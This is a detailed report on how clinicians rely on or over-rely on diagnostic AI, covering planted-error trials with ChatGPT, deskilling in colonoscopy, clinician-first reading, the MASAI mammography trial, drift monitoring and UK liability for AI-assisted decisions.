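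An endorsement that only makes doctors readier to follow a tool could still benefit patients if the tool is right more often than the doctors when they disagree, but it is harmful if the tool is right less often. If the tool is right in 20 of every 30 disagreements, endorsement raises the number of correct final answers in those 30 cases from 17 to 19. If the doctors are right in 20 of the 30, it lowers the number from 19 to 17.

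Telling clinicians how accurate a tool is doesn't always change how much they rely on it. The August 2026 *JAMA* essay on human oversight cites algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians, according to Medical Economics. Experienced radiologists might therefore read images much as they did before, even if a guideline correctly describes a tool as better than most radiologists.

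### What the NHS planned to teach

Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab published their second report, *Developing Healthcare Workers' Confidence in AI*, in September 2022. It proposed basic education about AI for all health and care staff, advanced education tailored to each person's role, and training on each product for its users. It divided roles into five groups: setting national policy, leading the local adoption of AI, creating it, installing and monitoring it, and using it to care for patients.

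A basic course on AI can teach a nurse what a false positive is and why a tool may do worse on patients unlike those in its training data. An advanced course for clinicians can cover automation bias and how to weigh an output against other evidence. But to learn that her hospital's fracture software often misses scaphoid fractures, a doctor needs training on that product, and someone must have measured how often it misses them. The supplier knows the product best but has little commercial reason to dwell on its mistakes, so it would be better to base this training on the hospital's own validation results.

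Training has been slow to reach clinicians. Health Education England and the University of Manchester published a framework of the AI skills that staff need in early 2023, shortly before Health Education England became part of NHS England. The framework helps course designers decide what to teach, but it doesn't provide the training itself. In the Royal College of Physicians' 2025 survey, 79% of doctors said they needed training in clinical AI tools and 66% said they had no access to it. In September 2026, four years after the second report, the National Commission was still recommending that healthcare providers equip their staff to use AI.

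Training is similarly scarce in France, where only 7.8% of the cardiovascular professionals surveyed had formal training in AI. After adjustment for other characteristics, those with training had 5.85 times the odds of placing high trust in AI for diagnosis (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 24.69). By Health Education England's reasoning, more trust is not an aim in itself, so this association is not enough to show that training works. People who already trusted AI may also have been more likely to sign up for courses.

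### Trained doctors with wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan tested what trained doctors do when a language model is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course, far more AI training than most clinicians get, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

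Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, in person or by video call. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources, but didn't have to use either. For 22 randomly chosen doctors, all six recommendations were free of errors. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six, intending them to be ones a trained doctor could identify. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each diagnosis, and proposed next steps.

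| | All advice sound | Half of advice flawed | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures are averages over six cases, only three of which had flawed advice, so they understate the effect of the errors in those three. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with sound advice, it got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

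The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled by wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25, in which case the course would have prevented nearly half the loss.

The comparison group received correct advice on every case, so the 14-point difference combines any harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. A doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation and reasoned as well as she could alone might still score below a colleague who received the right answer. The trial would have needed another group with no AI to separate the two effects.

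An earlier trial by the same team did include a group without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* recruited 60 doctors in Pakistan, trained them all in using AI, and randomised whether they could use the model. LUMS, the Lahore university that employs the lead researcher, reported results for 58 doctors, in which those with GPT-4o averaged 71% and those with conventional resources averaged 43%. If doctors in the later trial would also have scored far lower without AI, the group given flawed advice may still have done better than it would have unaided. This is only a possibility, because the two trials tested different doctors at different times.

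The gain was 28 points in the sister trial but 2 points in the first Goh trial, whose US doctors had no special training in using the model. Training could explain part of that difference, but the US doctors also scored 74% without the model, which left them less room to improve, and they used an earlier version of GPT-4. Randomising the training itself would test its effect better than comparing two trials this different.

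### Whether any wrong advice would do the same

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors make diagnoses, responded to the trial by arguing that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. On this view, Qazi and colleagues showed that doctors become less accurate when misled, which would also happen with a mistaken colleague or a misprinted textbook, so the result is weak evidence about automation itself.

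The objection is valid for the trial's design. No group received the same errors from a human source, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the advice coming from a machine. The Gaube experiment did vary the supposed source of the advice, and this made little difference to the harm, which supports Zwaan and her colleagues.

Whether doctors would have believed the same error from a person matters less to a hospital deciding whether its safeguards are adequate. If the hospital relies on doctors to catch a language model's errors, and trained doctors miss many of them, patients are at risk either way. The source of the advice can also matter outside the experiment. A doctor can ask a colleague to explain their reasoning and may know how often that colleague has been wrong. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to hundreds of doctors who never discuss it with each other.

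The objection is strongest on the choice of remedy. If doctors defer to wrong advice from any source, practice in listing alternative diagnoses and looking for evidence against the favoured one may help more than lessons on how language models work. If they defer to AI in particular, lessons about AI should help more. A trial could test this by attributing the flawed recommendations to a colleague for some doctors and to AI for the rest, and by teaching half of each group about AI and the other half about general diagnostic reasoning.

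### Testing the training itself

To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to randomise clinicians to receive it or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong outputs. They would also need more participants than the Pakistani trial, which had 44 doctors and a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If they ran that trial once with 44 trained doctors and once with 44 untrained ones, the margin on the difference between the results would be about 8 points, so they could easily miss the benefit of a course that halved the loss from 14 points to 7.

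Several studies come close to testing whether a course changes how clinicians rely on AI, but they don't isolate the course's effect. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then worked through practice cases in a web application with a chatbot. The students didn't reliably tell when the AI was helping them and when it was misleading them. This was a small pilot. The students hadn't started clinical placements and may have lacked the medical knowledge to recognise a bad answer, which a lecture on AI wouldn't supply.

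Another trial, by Teng and colleagues, exposed pre-clinical students to plausible errors from a language model. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research, reports that the trial had 111 participants and aimed to find out how susceptible they were to misinformation. That is a different question from whether teaching makes students less susceptible.

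Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists a short version of product-specific training, which included 50 example cases. The training may have helped, but it wasn't enough to make the radiologists combine the AI's predictions well with their own judgement.

Research on industrial control rooms suggests that letting people experience the tool's mistakes is a more promising method. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some were only told that the aid could fail, while others saw it fail. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the relevant information before accepting its later diagnoses, but they still didn't always check enough.

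A hospital could copy this by building a session from its own records. Radiologists would read past scans alongside the software's output, including scans where the software was wrong, and then learn the true diagnosis. The session would also need correct outputs that look wrong. If all the surprising outputs were errors, radiologists might learn to reject anything surprising and start relying on the software too little.

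Training may also work better with support at the moment of decision. The traffic-light nudge raised the scores of doctors who had already had AI training. Guidance on AI literacy, including the EU's original legal duty, concentrates on what people know, but a doctor who knows that language models make mistakes that sound confident can still fail to recognise one in practice.

### Losing the skill needed to check

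Even good training may fade if the tool does most of the work afterwards. A radiologist can catch a cancer the tool missed only if she can find cancers herself, and a doctor who always has help gets less practice at working without it. The doctors interviewed for the General Medical Council mentioned this risk, often called deskilling. According to Medical Economics, the *JAMA* essay also gives it as one reason why having a human double-check an AI can make the results worse.

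The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the live video. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021.

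After AI was introduced, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers mainly wanted to see how well doctors did in the examinations without AI, once they had begun to get used to its help.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

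The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If patients in the two periods were alike, doctors working without AI were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every 100 patients they examined. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

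The study was observational, however, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the rate. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, such as the reason for their referral.

The results with AI are another reason for caution. This kind of software usually helps doctors find more adenomas, yet the detection rate with AI was lower than the rate without it had been a few months earlier. The doctors' skill may have declined, with the AI making up only part of the loss. Alternatively, adenomas may have been less common or harder to find in the later patients, in which case some of the decline in detection was not due to a loss of skill.

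Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose an ability built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen, and so searched the image less actively when it was off. That would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but a reminder or a few sessions without AI might reverse it, whereas lost skill could take longer to rebuild. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened.

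If the effect is real, a doctor who meets a rule requiring competence to use a tool, such as New Zealand's, may later stop meeting it. She may be less able to check the software a year after her hospital installed it, and she may not notice, because the software now finds much of what she would have missed. A hospital could detect the decline by scheduling some sessions without AI and tracking each doctor's results in them. If the AI does improve detection, though, patients examined in those sessions would go without its help.

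## Who judges first, and what feedback follows

Training requires clinicians to resist habits they may not notice. A hospital can also make those habits harder to follow by deciding when clinicians see an AI output and who else looks at the case. For example, a radiologist can't simply copy the software's answer if she has to enter her own before seeing it. The table uses a mammogram to show four ways to organise the work.

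| Arrangement | What happens to the mammogram |
|---|---|
| AI first | The software marks the image, and the radiologist reads it with the marks visible |
| Clinician first, then AI | The radiologist records a decision, sees the marks, and keeps or changes her decision |
| Independent readings with arbitration | Radiologists and software read the image separately, and a further review settles disagreements |
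| Allocation by the AI's certainty | The software scores the image, and the score determines who reads it |

### AI first

Clinicians most often see the AI output before they decide, according to *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). This order is quick and can direct attention to an urgent finding. But Health Education England warns that clinicians may stop looking for contrary evidence once an early output seems reasonable. They may then never fully form their own opinion.

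Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared this order with its opposite. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image, and eight entered provisional answers before seeing the results. When the AI flagged a finding, the group that saw its results from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, and the other group 65%.

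On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the AI-first group was right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%). If these differences are real, showing the AI's output first produces more correct answers with any tool that is right more than two-thirds of the time. But the groups were small, and chance could explain the differences. For findings that needed immediate care, the order made little difference to how often the radiologists reported what the AI had flagged, perhaps because they examined these findings more carefully anyway.

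### Clinician first, then AI

Health Education England's interviewees proposed withholding the AI's output until the clinician has recorded an opinion. She would then see the output and record whether she had changed her mind. The hospital would keep her first assessment, the AI's prediction and her final decision. For example, the emergency doctor examining the tender wrist would enter "probable fracture", see "no fracture" from the software, and then record that she still wanted a splint and a second scan.

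Radiology already has a similar practice. An on-call radiologist writes an urgent report, a specialist later adds to it, and the department keeps the original. Health Education England expects such a record to make clinicians think about why they accept or reject an output, and to let others review the decision later. Its interviewees wanted recording to be as automatic as possible. A rushed doctor could still defeat the purpose by entering a quick guess just to see the output, and a doctor who expects lawyers to read the record might enter a cautious judgment.

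Health Education England acknowledges that the proposal also has a drawback, because people are more likely to reject correct advice when it arrives late. The veterinary radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they kept it about 95% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so the disagreement didn't prompt the extra check it should have. Entering a first answer took no measurable extra time.

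Other doctors have been much more willing to change their minds. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw the AI's recommendation. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those, and 96% of the diagnoses they accepted were right. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. Professors accepted 66% of conflicting recommendations, compared with 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. These doctors had one main diagnosis to reconsider for each image, while the veterinary radiologists had 33 answers, which may explain part of the difference.

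Answering first doesn't reliably protect doctors from wrong advice either. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of GPs who assessed skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice, wrong advice reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, yet the GPs' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that this difficulty is inherent in using very accurate software. Such software can improve on a doctor's decision only by contradicting her, and doctors don't know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe. Having the clinician judge first reveals the conflict, but she still needs a way to resolve it, such as a further test or a second reader.

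### Clinician first in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in Kenya that shows how clinicians responded when AI checked their work on real patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model. The model read what the officer had entered in the patient's record and raised a red alert if the entry appeared wrong or harmful.

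Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. This points to under-reliance, although the clinicians, who had the patient in front of them, may sometimes have had reasons that the experts couldn't see in the notes.

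Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate treatment plans, but the trial found no clear reduction in treatment failures within 14 days. The adjusted odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Only about 2% of patients in either group had a treatment failure, so even good advice could not have lowered the rate by much.

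*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation at the same network of clinics, suggests one reason clinicians ignored the advice. They said they had lost confidence in the tool when some of its responses didn't fit the case. A few bad responses may therefore have led them to ignore many good ones.

### Cognitive forcing

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Other designs show AI advice only when the user asks for it, or make the user wait for it to load. The best-known study is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Fogliato and colleagues report that people in the study who decided before seeing the AI's advice relied less on it when it was wrong. They also note that the participants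 were lay people and that cognitive forcing can slow decisions.

A compulsory pause can help a doctor who uses the time to look for evidence, but it may only make others more suspicious of all advice. In an emergency, the pause can do harm. A stroke team shouldn't have to wait for an alert about bleeding in the brain, so a hospital might reserve cognitive forcing for decisions where a minute's delay doesn't matter.

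### A trial of both orders with a language model

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on 70 US doctors, using the same written cases and scoring as the Goh diagnosis trial. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case independently, compare its view with the doctor's, and criticise both. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4, and then revised or kept those answers.

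| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources | 75% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The scores with ordinary sources are from the AI-second group's first answers. Both groups scored higher than this with AI, but the 3-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). In the AI-second group, consulting the AI improved these parts of the answer in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

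Doctors in the Goh trial gained only 2 points from GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to how they designed the collaboration, but it may also be because more of their doctors had used generative AI before. Their doctors also pasted in the whole case, so they were sure to get a full analysis. Some of the AI-second group's gain may have come from a second look at the case, because the comparison scores were for first answers.

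The trial is weak evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers didn't plant any errors. The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors could do well by following it. If its advice had been seriously wrong, the AI-first group might have lost its advantage, and the trial can't show whether answering first would have protected the other group.

When the doctor went first, her answer could influence the AI's, a problem that doesn't arise with ordinary image-reading software. The researchers had told GPT-4 to ignore the doctor's answers in its own analysis. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases where the AI went second, compared with 3% of those where it went first. A doctor who saw her own diagnosis on that list could mistake it for an independent second opinion and become surer of a wrong answer. A hospital could prevent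 this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, while still hiding the result from her until she has answered.

### Independent readings with arbitration

Breast screening already uses independent double reading, which keeps readers from influencing each other. Germany's programme settles the result through a consensus conference or arbitration when necessary, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Software can be added as another independent reader. Health Education England considers this arrangement inherently more robust against cognitive biases because the human readers reach their conclusions without seeing the AI's.

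The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD added AI software as a third reader alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. If the software's risk score passed a set threshold, the mammogram went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the researchers found three readings superior to the conventional method.

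This arrangement shifts the decision about how far to trust the software to the people who settle disagreements. Suppose that in 10,000 mammograms, the software flags 300 that both radiologists considered normal, and 6 of these show cancer, so each flag has a 2% chance of being right. If the conference dismisses them all, the third reading has added work without finding any more cancers. If it recalls all 300 women, 294 will have unnecessary tests. To do better, the conference members have to recognise signs that two colleagues missed, and they already know that the software flagged the image and the colleagues didn't.

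Independent readings also don't help when they all contain the same mistake. Both radiologists and the software might miss a cancer hidden by dense tissue, and the case wouldn't go to arbitration because there would be no disagreement. The method also needs several readers, and a GP deciding about a mole during a ten-minute appointment usually has no one to arbitrate.

### Allocation by the AI's certainty

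Radiologists are scarce, and double reading takes a lot of their time even though almost all screening mammograms are normal. A screening service can save some of that time by using AI software to select which mammograms need two readers. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this in Sweden. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

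*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years. These include cancers that the readers missed and some that grew later.

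| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The AI group's interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that the rate was unlikely to be more than 20% higher, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it hasn't shown that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

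The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret because the trial could count only cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 followed. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

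Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country, with radiologists of moderate to high experience. Less experienced radiologists, who followed wrong suggestions more often in the Dratsch experiment, might not do as well.

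### Why MASAI is evidence about a pathway

MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening service. The AI group differed from the control group in how many people read each mammogram, how the service chose which ones to read twice, and whether the readers saw the software's marks. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes or show how much a radiologist trusted any particular mark.

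Sensitivity could rise even if the radiologists relied on the software too much. If they accepted every correct mark but stopped looking carefully at unmarked areas, they would miss cancers they could have found alone. The service would still find more cancers overall if the software helped them find a larger number that they would otherwise have missed. A service may not need to separate these effects if it is only deciding whether to adopt the whole pathway, but it does if it plans to change the pathway, for example by using less experienced readers.

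Allocation by score is also least safe when the software gives a cancer a low score, because the image then gets one reader instead of two, and that reader may expect it to be normal. In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending some cases to the AI alone, which would remove that protection for those cases.

Kristina Lång, who leads the MASAI trial, says that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. She calls it "a rather low bar to get started", since it mainly involves connecting software to existing systems. But a service can expect results similar to the trial's only if it also uses the software in the same way. Guidance that just told each radiologist to exercise judgement would leave out most of what MASAI tested. Useful guidance would have to specify the software version, the score at which a mammogram gets a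 second reader, the experience readers need, and whether they see the software's marks before or after their own reading. It would also need a rule for disagreements and a plan for returning to double reading if the software fails.

The software version matters because the same score can mean something different after an update. MASAI used version 1.7. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers seen by only one reader would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. To judge whether this is an improvement overall, the service would also need to know how many healthy women the new version sends to a second reader. Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval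 cancers.

### Why seeing the results may not be enough

Whether the clinician or the AI judges first, clinicians can learn how far to trust the AI only if they find out which outputs were wrong, and often they don't. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may never hear that another hospital diagnosed cancer a year later. Vinas and colleagues found in two online experiments, with 223 doctors in total, that even doctors who see every result may draw the wrong conclusion.

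Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others, which left many patients without a useful treatment. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. They rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

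In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The doctors rated it 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others. Vinas and colleagues didn't ask these doctors how reliable the AI was.

The doctors' own choices may have kept them from seeing the evidence. The table shows roughly what a typical doctor in the second experiment would have seen, based on how often the group gave the drug.

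| AI label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Low sensitivity | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

About 70% of patients in every group recovered. But the doctor saw twice as many successful treatments among the patients labelled highly sensitive, because she had treated twice as many of them. If she remembered the successes and didn't calculate the rates, her experience would have seemed to confirm the label.

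The doctors may also have had good reason to believe the AI. They knew nothing else about the disease, and since nobody had told them the system was experimental, they may have assumed someone had validated it. Real doctors could draw on the patient's history and their own knowledge. The researchers accept that some of this behaviour could be reasonable deference, and advise caution in applying the results to ordinary practice. But feedback in hospitals is usually slower and less complete than in these experiments, so hospitals probably need to work out the rates for their clinicians instead of leaving them to learn from memory.

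### Collecting the evidence

The most direct method is to follow patients until the right answer is known, but this takes time. MASAI's final results appeared just over three years after the last woman joined. A hospital also has to follow the patients whom the software cleared, or it will learn about false alarms but not about missed disease. Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look like a false alarm, as when a nurse responds to a deterioration alert and the patient recovers.

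Audits of overrides give faster results. Reviewers judge who was right in cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed, much as the Kenyan experts did. Counting overrides isn't enough, since researchers couldn't tell from the count alone why radiologists in the US study accepted more blood-clot alerts over time. The audit should also include some cases where the clinician and the AI agreed, or it will miss the errors they share. The decision record would make audits much easier, since it shows whether a doctor agreed with the AI from the start or changed her mind.

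Hospitals also need to watch for drift, a change in a tool's performance over time. *A Framework for the safe, efficient and effective implementation, use and maintenance* of AI in London's health services requires a monitoring plan for each AI product. One organisation can do most of the monitoring for the others, but each must check the results where local data or use could affect them. Organisations should also report new risks so that others using the product hear about them. The framework calls for monitoring of the data, model and infrastructure, which could detect that a tool has become less accurate but not that a radiologist has stopped questioning it.

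Small hospitals may struggle to detect drift on their own. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients a month with bleeding in the brain, and its software normally finds 90% of them. If the software finds only 16 one month, its sensitivity may have fallen to 80%, but a result at least that low would happen by chance in about one month in eight. Several hospitals that combined their figures could detect a real fall sooner. The monitoring by manufacturers that the National Commission recommended could also help.

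Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, such as software that attaches a result to the wrong patient. They are a poor guide to how often a tool fails, because staff don't report every error and nobody counts the cases that went well. Health Education England warns that unreported failures can make clinicians less critical of a tool. It also cites a suggestion that investigators consider cognitive bias when looking for the causes of an incident involving AI.

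ECRI, a US nonprofit that researches patient safety, made AI in diagnosis the top concern in its annual report. Its 14 recommendations for healthcare providers appear in the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis*. They include requiring staff to document their use of AI and how it affects diagnosis, training staff to identify and report errors, investigating staff concerns, assessing clinicians' skills regularly, and checking whether a tool works differently for different groups of patients. A hospital that took these steps would collect much of the evidence it needs, but none of the 14 recommendations is to tell clinicians how often they were right to accept or reject an output.

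### Giving the results to clinicians

Suppose a hospital keeps decision records, and over a year a radiologist's first answer differs from the software's on 40 scans with a yes-or-no result. Later tests show that the software was right on 25 of these scans, and that she rejected its answer on 13 of them. She was right on the other 15, but switched to the software's wrong answer on 3. A general warning about automation bias would be the wrong advice for her, because her main problem is under-reliance. Reviewing the 13 scans might show her what the software detects that she tends to miss.

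Forty cases is still too few for a department to rank its radiologists on the results. Gaube and colleagues suggest using a library of selected cases to show a tool's strengths and weaknesses. A department could keep adding cases from its own audits, so that each radiologist learns from the errors her colleagues have encountered as well as those she has seen herself.

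## How responsibility and liability push confidence up or down

A radiologist might learn from her department's records that the software is usually right when it disagrees with her, which should make her more willing to follow it. But nearly all professional guidance makes her responsible for the decision, so she may also think about who would blame her if things went wrong. That can change her decision even when the patient and the tool are the same.

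Suppose a doctor judges that missing a disease would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. She should order a scan whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss feel twice as bad, her threshold drops to about 5%. If she is more afraid of being criticized for scanning people on the software's advice, and an unnecessary scan feels twice as bad, her threshold rises to about 18%. She could therefore rely on the software's flag to different degrees in these three situations while being equally confident in it.

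### Who is exposed in each outcome

Whether a doctor follows or rejects an AI output, several people or organisations may have to answer for the result. The doctor's regulator can discipline her even if no patient was harmed. A harmed patient can claim compensation for negligence, but must prove that the care was unreasonable and that this caused the harm. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability), and an NHS trust also owes its patients a duty of care that it can't pass on to anyone else. Manufacturers face strict product liability, so the patient must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

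The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement in July 2026 on how the existing law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, applies the statement to clinical negligence. The table shows roughly what this means for a doctor employed by an NHS trust.

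| What the doctor does | Doctor | Employer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a right output | Little exposure | Little exposure | Little exposure |
| Follows a wrong output | Negligent if relying on it was unreasonable; discipline in serious cases | Answers for her negligence, and for choosing a poor tool or training her badly | Strictly liable if the software was defective and counts as a product |
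| Rejects a right output | Negligent if rejecting it was unreasonable; discipline in serious cases | Answers for her negligence | Little exposure, because the tool worked |
| Rejects a wrong output | Little exposure | Little exposure for this patient | Little exposure until the error harms someone |

Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor who turns out to be wrong is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. A radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag would have a defence if competent colleagues would have read the image the same way. Her defence would be weaker if she didn't understand the tool or had not properly overseen its outputs.

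A patient's case is hardest when the doctor reasonably followed a wrong output. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that the claim against the doctor fails because she was not negligent. The patient could then turn to the manufacturer, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical goods. Radiology equipment with built-in AI might count as a product under the Act, but a chatbot might not. The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee. If a doctor consults a chatbot on her own phone, its maker may therefore be among those least likely to share liability.

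Avoiding AI doesn't remove the risk of liability. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who might be negligent for not using a system that is effective at finding tumours, if that choice doesn't withstand logical analysis. The patient would still have to show what would probably have happened if the radiologist had used the AI. This could be difficult with a language model, which may answer the same question differently later.

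### Mock jurors and a missed bleed

Few courts have decided cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people considered two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

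| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About one-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

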